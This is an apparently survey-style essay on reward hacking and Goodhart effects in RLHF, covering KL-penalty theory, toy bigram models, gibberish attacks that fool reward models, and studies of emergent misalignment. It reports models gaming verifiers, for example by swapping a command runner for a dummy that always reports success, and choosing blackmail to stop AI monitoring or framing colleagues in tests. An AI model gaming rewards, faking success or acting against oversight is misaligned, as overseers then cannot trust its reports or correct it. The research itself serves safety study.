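*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper's result depends on how quickly large values become rare in the base model's outputs. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. A power law such as t⁻³ is heavy-tailed, while a normal distribution is not.

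The theorem applies when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model and has a finite mean. Then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an expected proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the base model below ε.

The proof constructs such a policy. It picks a high threshold t, raises the total probability of outputs above t to c/t, and keeps the relative odds within each group unchanged. Each of these outputs is worth more than t, so together they add about c or more to the expected reward. The KL cost is at most about

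(c/t) · ln(1/P(reward > t)).

When the reward has a heavy tail, log(1/P(reward > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold t rises. If the tail is instead exponential, with P(reward > t) = e^(−t), the logarithm equals t and the KL divergence stays near c nats however high the threshold is.

For example, suppose P(error > t) = t⁻³ and the policy raises this probability to t^(−0.8):

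| Threshold t | Probability under the base model | Probability under the policy | Gain in expected reward, at least about | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 0.00063 | 6.3 | 0.012 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000016 | 15.8 | 0.0005 |

The second policy gains more reward for less KL, and it differs from the base model in only about 16 outputs per million.

A companion theorem shows that if the true reward is light-tailed, its expected value must approach the base model's value as the KL divergence approaches zero. So there are policies with an arbitrarily high proxy reward that are no better than the base model on the true reward, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". The word "catastrophic" is a little misleading, since these policies waste the training rather than do harm. If the true reward is also heavy-tailed, the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. In the comments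 on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post that preceded the paper, the author replied to a question that the expected true reward in this case "could be anything".

The theorem doesn't predict which policy training will find. With a heavy upper tail, the normalising sum Z is infinite at every λ above zero, so there is no tilted distribution and the penalised reward has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase reward and KL divergence together than settle on a policy that exploits the reward with almost no KL divergence.

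They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target by adjusting β, as Ziegler and colleagues did. At a fixed KL, the policy can make its rare hacks more extreme if it also makes them rarer or lowers the quality of its ordinary outputs. Once hacks supply most of the reward, lower ordinary quality reduces the reward only slightly, so they expect quality to decline. They argue this informally, using a three-parameter picture of training, and don't prove it.

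### A bigram version with 21 sequences

A finite vocabulary and a maximum length bound the reward, so no toy model satisfies the theorem exactly. Neither does a real language model with a limited context. Kwa and colleagues call such bounded rewards "effectively" heavy-tailed if they fit a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values.

A small constructed example approximates this heavy-tailed error. The base model generates S with probability 1/8 at the start and after another S, and it always generates G after G. In 20 tokens it can produce only 21 sequences, each a run of S tokens followed by G tokens. If a run of k S tokens has error 2ᵏ, then the probability of an error of at least 2ᵏ is 8⁻ᵏ = (2ᵏ)⁻³, so the tail follows the same t⁻³ law up to the maximum error of 2²⁰, about one million.

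The base model writes 20 S tokens about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Raising this probability to one in 65,536 adds 16 to the expected proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.00045 nats from the base model. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in its expected value to at most 0.015, so nearly all of the gain in proxy reward is error.

The KL divergence needed for a given gain depends on the policy family. A policy with a separate table for each position can represent this change exactly, but a policy that uses one table throughout has to raise the probability of S after every S. This also makes shorter runs more common, and the same gain then requires a KL divergence of about 0.12 nats.

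With an ordinary KL penalty, the tilted distribution exists in this example because the reward has a ceiling, but it changes abruptly with β. At β = 34,400 the policy writes the full run about once in 65,000 outputs, and at β = 25,000 it does so more than half the time. At any β near the values in earlier sections, the policy almost always writes the full run, and its KL divergence is about 42 nats. An experimenter who wants the policy to exploit the reward with almost no KL divergence should therefore limit the divergence directly. The behavior under the penalty agrees with Kwa and colleagues' guess that reward and KL would usually rise together.

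A reader of the forum post objected that, in practice, a policy could only be learned this way if some of the extreme rewards came up during training, and rewards large enough to change the policy should be easy to spot as outliers. The toy model supports this, since seven out of eight base-model outputs have an error of 1 and the full run has an error of about a million. The author accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in a claim about detecting these policies from their behaviour. The remaining worry was about future forms of reinforcement learning that generalise to situations absent from training, or whose rewards people cannot inspect.

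One remedy in the same discussion is to cap how much more likely the policy can make any action. If the policy could make a whole sequence at most 1,000 times more likely, the full run in the toy could add only about a billionth to the expected reward. Another remedy is to bound the reward, although this can introduce a new misspecification. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fell below the clipping point.

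### Light tails are not enough

Optimizing the proxy works much better when the error is independent of the true reward and both have tails that fall faster than any exponential. The weight exp(λ · (true + error)) then splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error, so tilting by the proxy changes the distribution of true reward exactly as tilting by the true reward would. If the true reward has a normal distribution with variance 1 and the error has variance 4, their averages rise by λ and 4λ. The true reward therefore keeps rising as λ grows, even though four fifths of the gain in the proxy comes from error.

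Kwa and colleagues state this result for all light-tailed distributions, which is too broad. If the error has an exponential tail, the tilted distribution does not exist above some finite λ, and the gain in true reward may still be small at that point.

The independence assumption is more doubtful. In the earlier example with sentences and jokes, the error never exceeded 4, but it was largest for the sequences with the highest proxy reward.

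Kwa and colleagues also show that it isn't enough for the errors to average zero at each level of true reward. In their counterexample, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Suppose we keep only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and then raise the threshold. Mediocre outputs with lucky errors soon crowd out the excellent ones, and the average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the mediocre outputs, those closest to 1 need the least luck.)

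A toy model can easily reproduce this kind of failure because it needs no extreme rewards. This kind is probably also more relevant to current reward models, judging by tests that Kwa and colleagues ran on two open ones, a model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed for the smaller model on random strings and for Starling on the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

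Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also ran an automated search for strings with high Starling rewards. The best string scored 2.24, but the chat model's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead write only outputs that rank in the top one in 600,000 of the chat model's outputs by reward.

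These tests measured the proxy reward, not its error, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Still, the evidence is against heavy tails in these models. Overoptimisation still occurs with learned rewards, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward. Profits and other measurements of real-world outcomes are more likely to have heavy tails.

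### A base model that is unsure what it imitates

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, look for the weakness in the base model. Developers train a base model to predict text by people, and if they trust anyone's behaviour, it is those people's. Prediction training keeps KL(people‖model) small, so the model must not rule out things people do, but it can still give some probability to things they never do. If a trusted person never takes some action but the model takes it 0.1% of the time, then for a policy identical to the model, KL(policy‖model) is zero and KL(policy‖person) is infinite.

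An example with two bigram grammars shows how much KL divergence a policy incurs by adopting a whole pattern of behaviour. Each grammar has two tokens and a random first token. Grammar A switches to the other token 90% of the time, and grammar B repeats the last token 90% of the time. The base model was trained mostly on A, and it gives each sequence 0.99 times its probability under A plus 0.01 times its probability under B.

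Now suppose that the policy follows B. The base model's probability for any sequence is at least one hundredth of B's, so the log ratio never exceeds ln 100 = 4.61. The KL divergence therefore cannot exceed 4.61 nats at any length. If the base model were A alone, the policy would pay 1.76 nats for every token after the first:

| Tokens | KL from the mixture (nats) | The same, per token | KL from grammar A alone (nats) |
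|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.57 | 0.46 | 15.8 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.046 | 174 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.0046 | 1,756 |

The policy accumulates nearly all of this KL divergence at the beginning, reaching 3.0 nats by the third token and 4.1 by the fifth. By then the text looks like grammar B, so the base model also predicts that B will continue, and later tokens add almost no divergence.

A policy can keep gaining reward after its KL penalty stops growing. If the proxy reward is 1 for each repeated token, following B instead of the base model gains about 7 over 10 tokens and 78 over 100 tokens. With β = 10, the penalty is about 46 in both cases, so switching fully to B lowers the penalized reward for the short text and raises it for the long one. Reporting KL per token would make the switch look ten times safer for the long text, because the same total KL is divided by ten times as many tokens.

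The mixture is not a bigram model, even though each of its parts is. Its chance of repeating a token is 10.8% at the first opportunity and 80% after three repeats in a row, so the next token depends on more than the last one. An ordinary bigram base model can't imitate this inference about the grammar, but it can reproduce the one-time increase in KL if each grammar has its own pair of tokens. The first token then determines the grammar, which is B with probability 0.01, and the sequence never leaves it. Switching to B adds 4.61 nats of KL at the first token and none afterwards. In this version, no uncertainty about the grammar remains after the first token.

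Cohen and colleagues prove a far more general result for Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that mixes all computable hypotheses about the data. Each hypothesis gets a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in its program. The theorem concerns an event that has never happened before. For each hypothesis, the mixture also contains another that makes the same predictions until that event and afterwards predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.

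The twin's program needs a fixed number of extra bits, Δ, to describe the event, the reward function and the search for a good policy. Its weight is therefore at least about 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Data from before the event can't change this ratio, because the two programs make identical predictions until then. Once the event occurs, a policy can follow the twins with a total KL divergence of about 0.69Δ nats. If Δ were 100, the total would be about 69 nats, however long the agent went on to live and however well the trusted people had behaved.

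More training data helps very little. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues don't conclude that the KL divergence is the wrong measure. If designers limited total variation distance to 0.01 instead, a policy could take a disastrous action 1% of the time even if the base model never took it. If the KL divergence is finite, the policy can't take any action that the base model rules out completely, but a careful predictor rules out very little.

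### The silent teacher

To see whether a real language model behaves similarly, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model, as both the base model and part of the environment. In a written conversation, the policy played a teacher and Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1, higher for more positive replies. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

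They first tried an ordinary KL penalty but found no β that restrained the policy and still let it learn, as Zhang and colleagues had found with their arithmetic puzzles. So they built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget for the episode. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because the policy had learned too little.

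With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. Silent exchanges are short, so the teacher could collect many of these rewards in 256 tokens. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. Both changes added most of their KL in the first few exchanges and little afterwards. With 10 nats, the teacher used most of its budget on the same strategy but was silent less consistently.

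Lengthening the episodes without increasing the total KL budget did not weaken the effect. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average KL per token was lower. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

A pattern that adds 10 nats of KL divergence has a probability of roughly one in 22,000 under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that so many real conversations contain a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, and they infer that Mixtral is more likely than people to continue such a pattern. This is plausible, but nobody counted such conversations in the training data. If empty turns are common in scraped transcripts, silence may add little KL divergence because Mixtral learned it from examples,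 rather than because Mixtral was uncertain.

The experiment demonstrates the one-off KL penalty in a large model but, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple enough to keep that penalty small. Silence was a simple strategy that happened to score well. The experiment also used only one task, with a crude reward, and the resulting behaviour was unhelpful rather than dangerous.

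The forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* asks whether limits on policy change explain why language models produce fewer bizarre solutions than the game-playing systems of the 2010s. In the only reply, a commenter took a similar view to the one above, arguing without measurements that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. It prevents gibberish, but the model can still write "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead naturally to a reward hack. The two-grammar calculation suggests how this could happen, since the sentences that carry out an unusual plan may be quite predictable once the plan appears in the text.

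Many of the algorithms in that discussion also limit each update relative to the *previous* policy. Small steps can still add up to a large divergence from the original base model, so this limit doesn't protect against drift as a fixed reference would. In course material on training from human feedback, Lambert notes that the developers of GLM-5 (2026) sped up learning by removing the penalty for diverging from a fixed reference, and that the report on Kimi K3 doesn't mention such a penalty.

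### A base model that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every hypothesis that still has a reasonable share of the weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

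In the two-grammar example, suppose the imitator keeps any hypothesis with at least 0.5% of the weight. At the second token, grammar B has 1%, so the imitator keeps both grammars. Repeating has probability 0.1 under A, and switching has probability 0.1 under B. The imitator therefore gives each action probability 0.1 and asks for help the other 80% of the time. If the trusted person then switches, B's weight falls to about 0.1% and the imitator drops it. From then on, the imitator acts like grammar A, and the policy can no longer follow B while keeping the KL divergence small.

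The guarantee follows from taking the minimum over the remaining hypotheses. As long as the trusted person's true behaviour is one of them, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than that person would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person, and it can never do anything the person would never do. If the cut-off is low enough, the true behaviour will, with high probability, remain among the hypotheses. In earlier work, Cohen and others proved that requests for help become rare over time.

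The method has drawbacks even in theory. A policy that stays this close to human behaviour may lose much of what makes a superhuman system useful, and someone has to be available to answer its queries. In practice, nobody can compute the imitator for a model of realistic size. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might omit an important hypothesis. With only two grammars, the imitator is easy to compute exactly, so experiments on a toy model could at least measure how much reward the policy loses and how often it needs help.

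## What can a toy model not show about large language models?

The designer of a toy experiment chooses the flaw in the reward, how likely the base model is to find it by chance, and everything else the policy can do. Nobody makes these choices for a large language model, whose reward may have flaws that nobody has noticed. The model may or may not find these flaws during training, and exploiting them may change how it behaves on unrelated tasks.

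### Flaws that nobody planted

A person has to think of each planted flaw, and most are simple, such as a missing check or a bonus for one token. Learned reward models can fail in much stranger ways. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that ranked first on a standard reward-model benchmark.

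The researchers used GRPO to train a second language model, the attacker, to raise the reward model's score. Because language models normally write fluent text, the search would have been limited to ordinary sentences, so the researchers scrambled the attacker's output before scoring it. In one version, a fixed random permutation swapped almost every token in the vocabulary for another. In the other, Qwen3-8B wrote the answer, and the researchers decoded its token IDs with Llama's vocabulary, where the same IDs stand for different text. In both versions, the attacker had to learn which of its tokens would become high-scoring nonsense after scrambling.

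| Text that the reward model scored | Mean reward | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | n/a |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Permuted vocabulary, before training | −18.2 | 1.1% |
| Permuted vocabulary, after training | 43.8 | 100% |
| Qwen tokens decoded as Llama tokens, after training | 33.6 | 97.6% |

One prompt was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The trained attacker's response repeated strings such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" and scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. A second reward model, built on Qwen, had the same weakness.

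Random tokens score badly, so the flaw is much more specific than a tendency to reward nonsense. It can also depend on length. In the version with Qwen as the attacker, the first 1,792 tokens of a response scored about 7 on average, but the full 2,048 tokens scored more than 30. The cause of this jump is unclear, and it seems unlikely that anyone would plant such a flaw in a toy model.

The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would find these strings. Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty, and the scrambling took the search outside normal language from the start. An ordinary policy would have to stop producing fluent text to find them, which a KL penalty discourages.

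Some accidental reward flaws are as simple as the ones a designer plants in a toy model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. A toy model with a bonus token is a fair model of this flaw. But the toy's designer knows the token in advance, whereas OpenAI noticed ChatGPT's habit of using these words after launching GPT-5.1 and traced it to the reward only after GPT-5.4.

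A richer toy could partly close this gap by using a learned reward model instead of a handwritten proxy. The reward model in the arithmetic-puzzle testbed, for example, overrated near misses, a flaw nobody had planned. Ten tokens and a length of six give only a million sequences, so a program could list every mistake a small reward model makes. The list would show how often learned flaws are simple and how they depend on the training data. But the toy couldn't reproduce a flaw that appears only after 1,800 tokens, and a small network trained on an artificial grammar may fail differently from a large one trained on human preferences.

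### Finding the exploit

Finding an exploit is easy in a model with 27 possible sequences, because exact gradients include every sequence and a few hundred samples usually contain most of them. A large model can complete training without sampling an exploit, in which case the flaw in the reward does no harm.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports this difficulty. The open-source research group built a testbed of about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind of exploit can fool its own verifier, and a secure verifier provides the true reward. The problem descriptions contain hints that could, in principle, let a model work out the exploit.

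The researchers tried many variations of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless they were prompted to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the two verifiers' rewards grew one-fifth as fast as the reward. Even this gap overstated the hacking, because many of the cases were genuine attempts with bugs that the tests missed.

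The models' abilities don't fully explain this. EleutherAI fine-tuned larger models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of the exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. A model that can find an exploit may therefore rarely try to. In a toy model, a single number, the base model's probability of producing the exploit, represents both ability and inclination.

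A toy model can show what happens after a policy discovers an exploit, but it can't predict which large model will discover one. Some large models find hacks more readily than others. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding tasks without telling them about the hacks. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily, although the researchers arranged the tasks to encourage exploration and used no KL penalty. GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. In one environment, Kimi never found a hack.

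Earlier training also affects the search. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied this in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* with an 85-million-parameter GPT-2. They trained the model from scratch to write out each step when adding numbers of up to N digits, then used reinforcement learning on numbers one or two digits longer. The reward was correct, so the policy had to discover a skill rather than an exploit.

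Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model had to process the extra digit. The base model was unusually uncertain at these tokens, and an error there always led to a wrong final answer. Models that had trained on longer numbers started out better but tended to stop improving during reinforcement learning. Vassoyan and colleagues suggest that these models explored less because they made fewer early mistakes.

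An ordinary KL penalty often pulled the critical tokens back towards their original probabilities. The researchers therefore multiplied each token's penalty by a power of the base model's certainty, defined as

certainty = (maximum entropy − entropy) / maximum entropy.

It is 0 when all tokens are equally likely and 1 when the model gives one token all the probability. A model trained on seven-digit numbers learned to add eight-digit ones much better with this penalty than with the ordinary one.

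The same change could remove the penalty for a hack. In the earlier two-token model, whose verifier ignores the opening token, the base model is equally likely to open with A or B. Its certainty at that point is zero, so the modified penalty for always opening with B is also zero, while the ordinary penalty is 0.69 nats. Relaxing the penalty where the base model is uncertain helps if the reward is right, as it was in the addition task, but can remove protection if the reward is wrong.

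The designer of a toy model can make an exploit hard to find by requiring several unlikely choices in a row. Five choices with a probability of 1% each have a joint probability of one in ten billion. This makes the exploit rare, but it doesn't reproduce a large language model working out the exploit from a hint.

Another option is to keep the task small and use a full language model as the policy. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote AI Safety Gridworlds as text so that language models could attempt it. AI Safety Gridworlds is a set of simple grid-based tasks that test reinforcement learning agents for unsafe behaviour. The experimenter still controls the reward but can no longer list every possible output.

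### Spread beyond the task

A bigram policy with one task has no other behaviour for the training to change, so it cannot show how habits spread from one task to another, as they can in large models. OpenAI applied its Nerdy reward only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without that prompt. Khalifa and colleagues trained models that learned to cheat on arithmetic puzzles, and the models also cheated on difficult programming problems. For the worst model, 14% of the programs that passed the visible tests were cheats.

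A toy model with several prompts that share parameters can reproduce this kind of spread. The spread of reward hacking into other kinds of misconduct, which researchers call emergent misalignment, is harder to model. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, produced it in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into the code, and the prompt included hints about both methods.

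After training the models with GRPO, the researchers put them in situations unrelated to coding. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for monitoring AI. In another, it could frame a colleague for a financial offence to expand its own role. Models that had learned to hack behaved worse overall than those that had not.

Inoculation prompting, which here meant adding a sentence to the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable in this case, largely prevented the spread, although the model still hacked. Jose and Stastny tested whether changing the model's beliefs beforehand would have the same effect. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described hacking more favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment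 scores were higher, at 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. The documents had already raised the score on the blackmail test before reinforcement learning, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded that test.

A made-up example shows one way this spread could happen. Suppose a model starts each task by adopting one of two characters, with the same probabilities on every task. It adopts the honest character 99% of the time and the rogue 1% of the time. On coding tasks, the rogue cheats half the time and the honest character cheats 1% of the time. On another task, the rogue commits sabotage half the time and the honest character never does, so the sabotage rate starts at 0.5%.

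If training on the coding tasks keeps only the cheating answers, in their original proportions, the rogue's share rises to

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 34%.

The model adopts its characters with the same probabilities elsewhere, so sabotage rises to 17%, although no one rewarded it. If the prompt permits cheating, and both characters therefore cheat half the time, cheating no longer distinguishes them, so the rogue's share stays at 1% and sabotage does not rise.

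This explains inoculation prompting, but it suggests that the documents should have worked too. If they make the honest character as willing to cheat as the rogue, training gives the rogue no advantage. In the real model, however, misconduct increased. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents changed what the model said about hacking without removing the link to misconduct that it had learned from ordinary text, and may have strengthened that link. When they used documents to create a new link, between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences, it did carry through reinforcement learning. A richer toy model could include either kind of link, but its designer would have to choose the link's strength without knowing how strong it is in human writing.

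Reward hacking does not always lead to broad misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov found almost none in their two models, despite frequent hacking. It didn't appear even when they told GPT-OSS that hacking was completely unacceptable and training continued to reward it. The same models did become broadly misaligned after supervised training on bad examples, so they were not immune to it. *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS and found misalignment in only some runs. The studies differ in their models and environments, and in whether the models learned about the hacks in advance.

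### A flaw that suits the remedy

Someone who designs both the flaw and the remedy can unintentionally make them fit each other. The forum post *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* tests a new algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on a reward with a planted bonus for one word. The policy, the smallest GPT-2, always continued the phrase "Of the existential philosophers,". The proxy reward was a sentiment classifier that scored most texts between −0.5 and 0.5, but any text containing "Nietzsche" scored 1. The true reward was the same classifier without the bonus.

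The algorithm assumes that reward hacking is "sharp", meaning that a small change in the policy brings a suspiciously large gain in reward. At each position, it estimates how much more reward the policy's most probable token would bring than a token sampled from the policy. If this advantage is unusually large, an extra term in the update makes the most probable token less likely.

"Nietzsche" appeared in 85% of the outputs from 50 policies trained with ordinary PPO and 26% of the outputs from 50 policies trained with this algorithm. True reward did not differ significantly between the two groups. The policies trained with this algorithm stayed closer to the base model, but they began to exploit the bonus towards the end of training, so the algorithm may have delayed the hack more than it prevented it.

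One commenter worried that the author had designed the experiment to suit the algorithm. There was only one bonus word to avoid, and the algorithm penalises one token at a time. With two bonus words, it might suppress each in turn as it became the most probable, but the post reports no such test. Another commenter asked which other techniques could have fixed the same problem. The ordinary policies used the same settings as the algorithm wherever the two methods shared them, and a stronger KL penalty might also have worked.

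The earlier example with plain sentences and jokes would be a harder test. Its proxy reward does not mark the second of two adjacent jokes as a hack, so penalising large gains could suppress good jokes along with bad ones.

Toy models can close this gap with little compute. An experimenter can choose a varied set of flaws before designing the remedy, preferably including some suggested by other people. Testing the remedy against two bonus words, an omitted check and a learned reward model would be much more convincing than testing it against one bonus word, even with the same small policy.

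Larger tests have since supported the idea that reward hacking is sharp. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalise large gradients, which steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when the parameters shift slightly. This worked better than a KL penalty in tests with learned reward models, handwritten rules for mathematics, and language models as judges. In one run without the gradient penalty, the gradient grew just as the policy started to fool the judge and its true reward collapsed.

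The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions, while language models choose discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also don't rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong. An exploit that works on every problem and tolerates small mistakes might well lie in such a region. A reader of the earlier post similarly argued that cheating is no longer fragile for someone skilled enough to recover from slips.

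### A different kind of optimisation

True reward can also rise and then fall in systems other than language models. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this pattern in small decision problems, such as moving around a grid or along the branches of a tree. They drew a true reward at random, made a series of proxies that differed from it more and more, and calculated how the policy changed as optimisation pressure increased. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases.

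They explain this geometrically, describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible descriptions form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each reward increases steadily in one direction across it. If the directions of the proxy and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first increases both. Eventually the path hits a face and has to continue along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

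In a constructed example with three outputs, true reward rises and then falls as proxy reward increases. A wrong answer, a good answer and a padded answer have true rewards of 0, 1 and 0.4, and proxy rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. Starting from equal probabilities, the path of steepest increase in proxy reward shifts probability from the wrong answer to the other two until the probabilities are 0, 0.44 and 0.56. True reward rises from 0.47 to 0.67. After that, proxy reward can increase only if probability moves from the good answer to the padded one, and true reward falls to 0.40 when the padded answer has all the probability.

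Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training before the true reward declines. Training ends when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below a threshold, which depends on an upper limit for the angle between the two rewards. In the three-output example, the angle is about 47 degrees, and using this value as the limit stops training exactly at the turn. The rule prevented the decline in all their experiments, but because it is designed for the worst possible true reward, it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

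The main objection to applying these results to language models is that language-model training probably follows a very different path. Karwowski and colleagues used value iteration, which computes a policy from full knowledge of the environment. Language-model training adjusts the weights of a network using samples, so it can't move freely in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest.

The starting point also differs, because their policies act completely at random when there is no optimisation pressure, whereas a language model already gives some outputs much higher probability than others. Suppose the base model in the three-output example gives the wrong answer 50% of the time, the padded answer 49% and the good answer 1%. As λ increases, the true reward of the tilted distribution rises from 0.21 to about 0.40 and stays there, because the good answer never becomes common. If the three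 answers start out equally likely, the same tilting raises true reward to a peak of 0.60 before it falls to 0.40. Whether true reward declines therefore depends on the base model as well as the rewards.

The 19.3% figure also depends on how the researchers randomly drew their rewards, and human preferences are not random draws. The stopping rule also needs a trustworthy limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. The gibberish attacks show that such a limit would be hard to justify for a learned reward model that performs very well on ordinary text but fails badly elsewhere.

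A richer toy model can remove some of these differences by using a small transformer, sampled answers and an uneven base model in place of value iteration. Researchers can then compare the result with the exact optimum. The multiplication testbed of Li and colleagues already has most of these features. Experiments on it showed how much the learning rate matters, but a developer can't use them to work out which rate would be dangerous for a model with billions of parameters.

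## How are toy results carried over to large models, and do they hold?

Applying a toy result to a large model takes a further argument, and researchers have four main ways to make one:

| What carries over | What the argument needs |
|---|---|
| A theorem | Evidence that the large model and its training satisfy the theorem's assumptions |
| A qualitative prediction, such as the direction of a change | A measurement of true reward in the large model that could contradict the prediction |
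| A trend across experiments of growing size | The same flaw and the same measurements at every size, with enough seeds to separate a trend from noise |
| A simulator | Records of real training runs to fit it to, and other real runs to test it on |

Qualitative predictions are less precise than the exact numbers a theorem can give, but they often still hold when the assumptions are only roughly true, whereas one false assumption may make the exact numbers useless.

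### Testing the rise and fall of true reward

In the example with plain sentences and jokes, true reward rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the base model. Testing this prediction in a large model requires many measurements of true reward, which are expensive if people have to supply them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by treating the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true reward.

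Their gold model had six billion parameters. It scored pairs of answers written by the policy, and the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. Most runs had no KL penalty, so the policy moved steadily away from the base model and each run gave a curve of gold reward against KL divergence.

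Gold reward rose and then fell with both methods. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gain over the base model:

best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constant a describes the early benefit of optimisation, and b describes the damage that builds up later. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Under the other formula, the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. That formula can't be right very close to the base model, where its slope is infinite.

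The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model. A six-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

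The rise and fall in true reward therefore carries over, but the fitted curves don't match the toy. Fitting either formula to the sentence-and-joke example at λ = 1 and λ = 2.5 predicts a gain at λ = 5, where true reward is well below the base model's. The position of the peak also differs between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar point, so a safe limit in nats for one method is a poor guide to the other.

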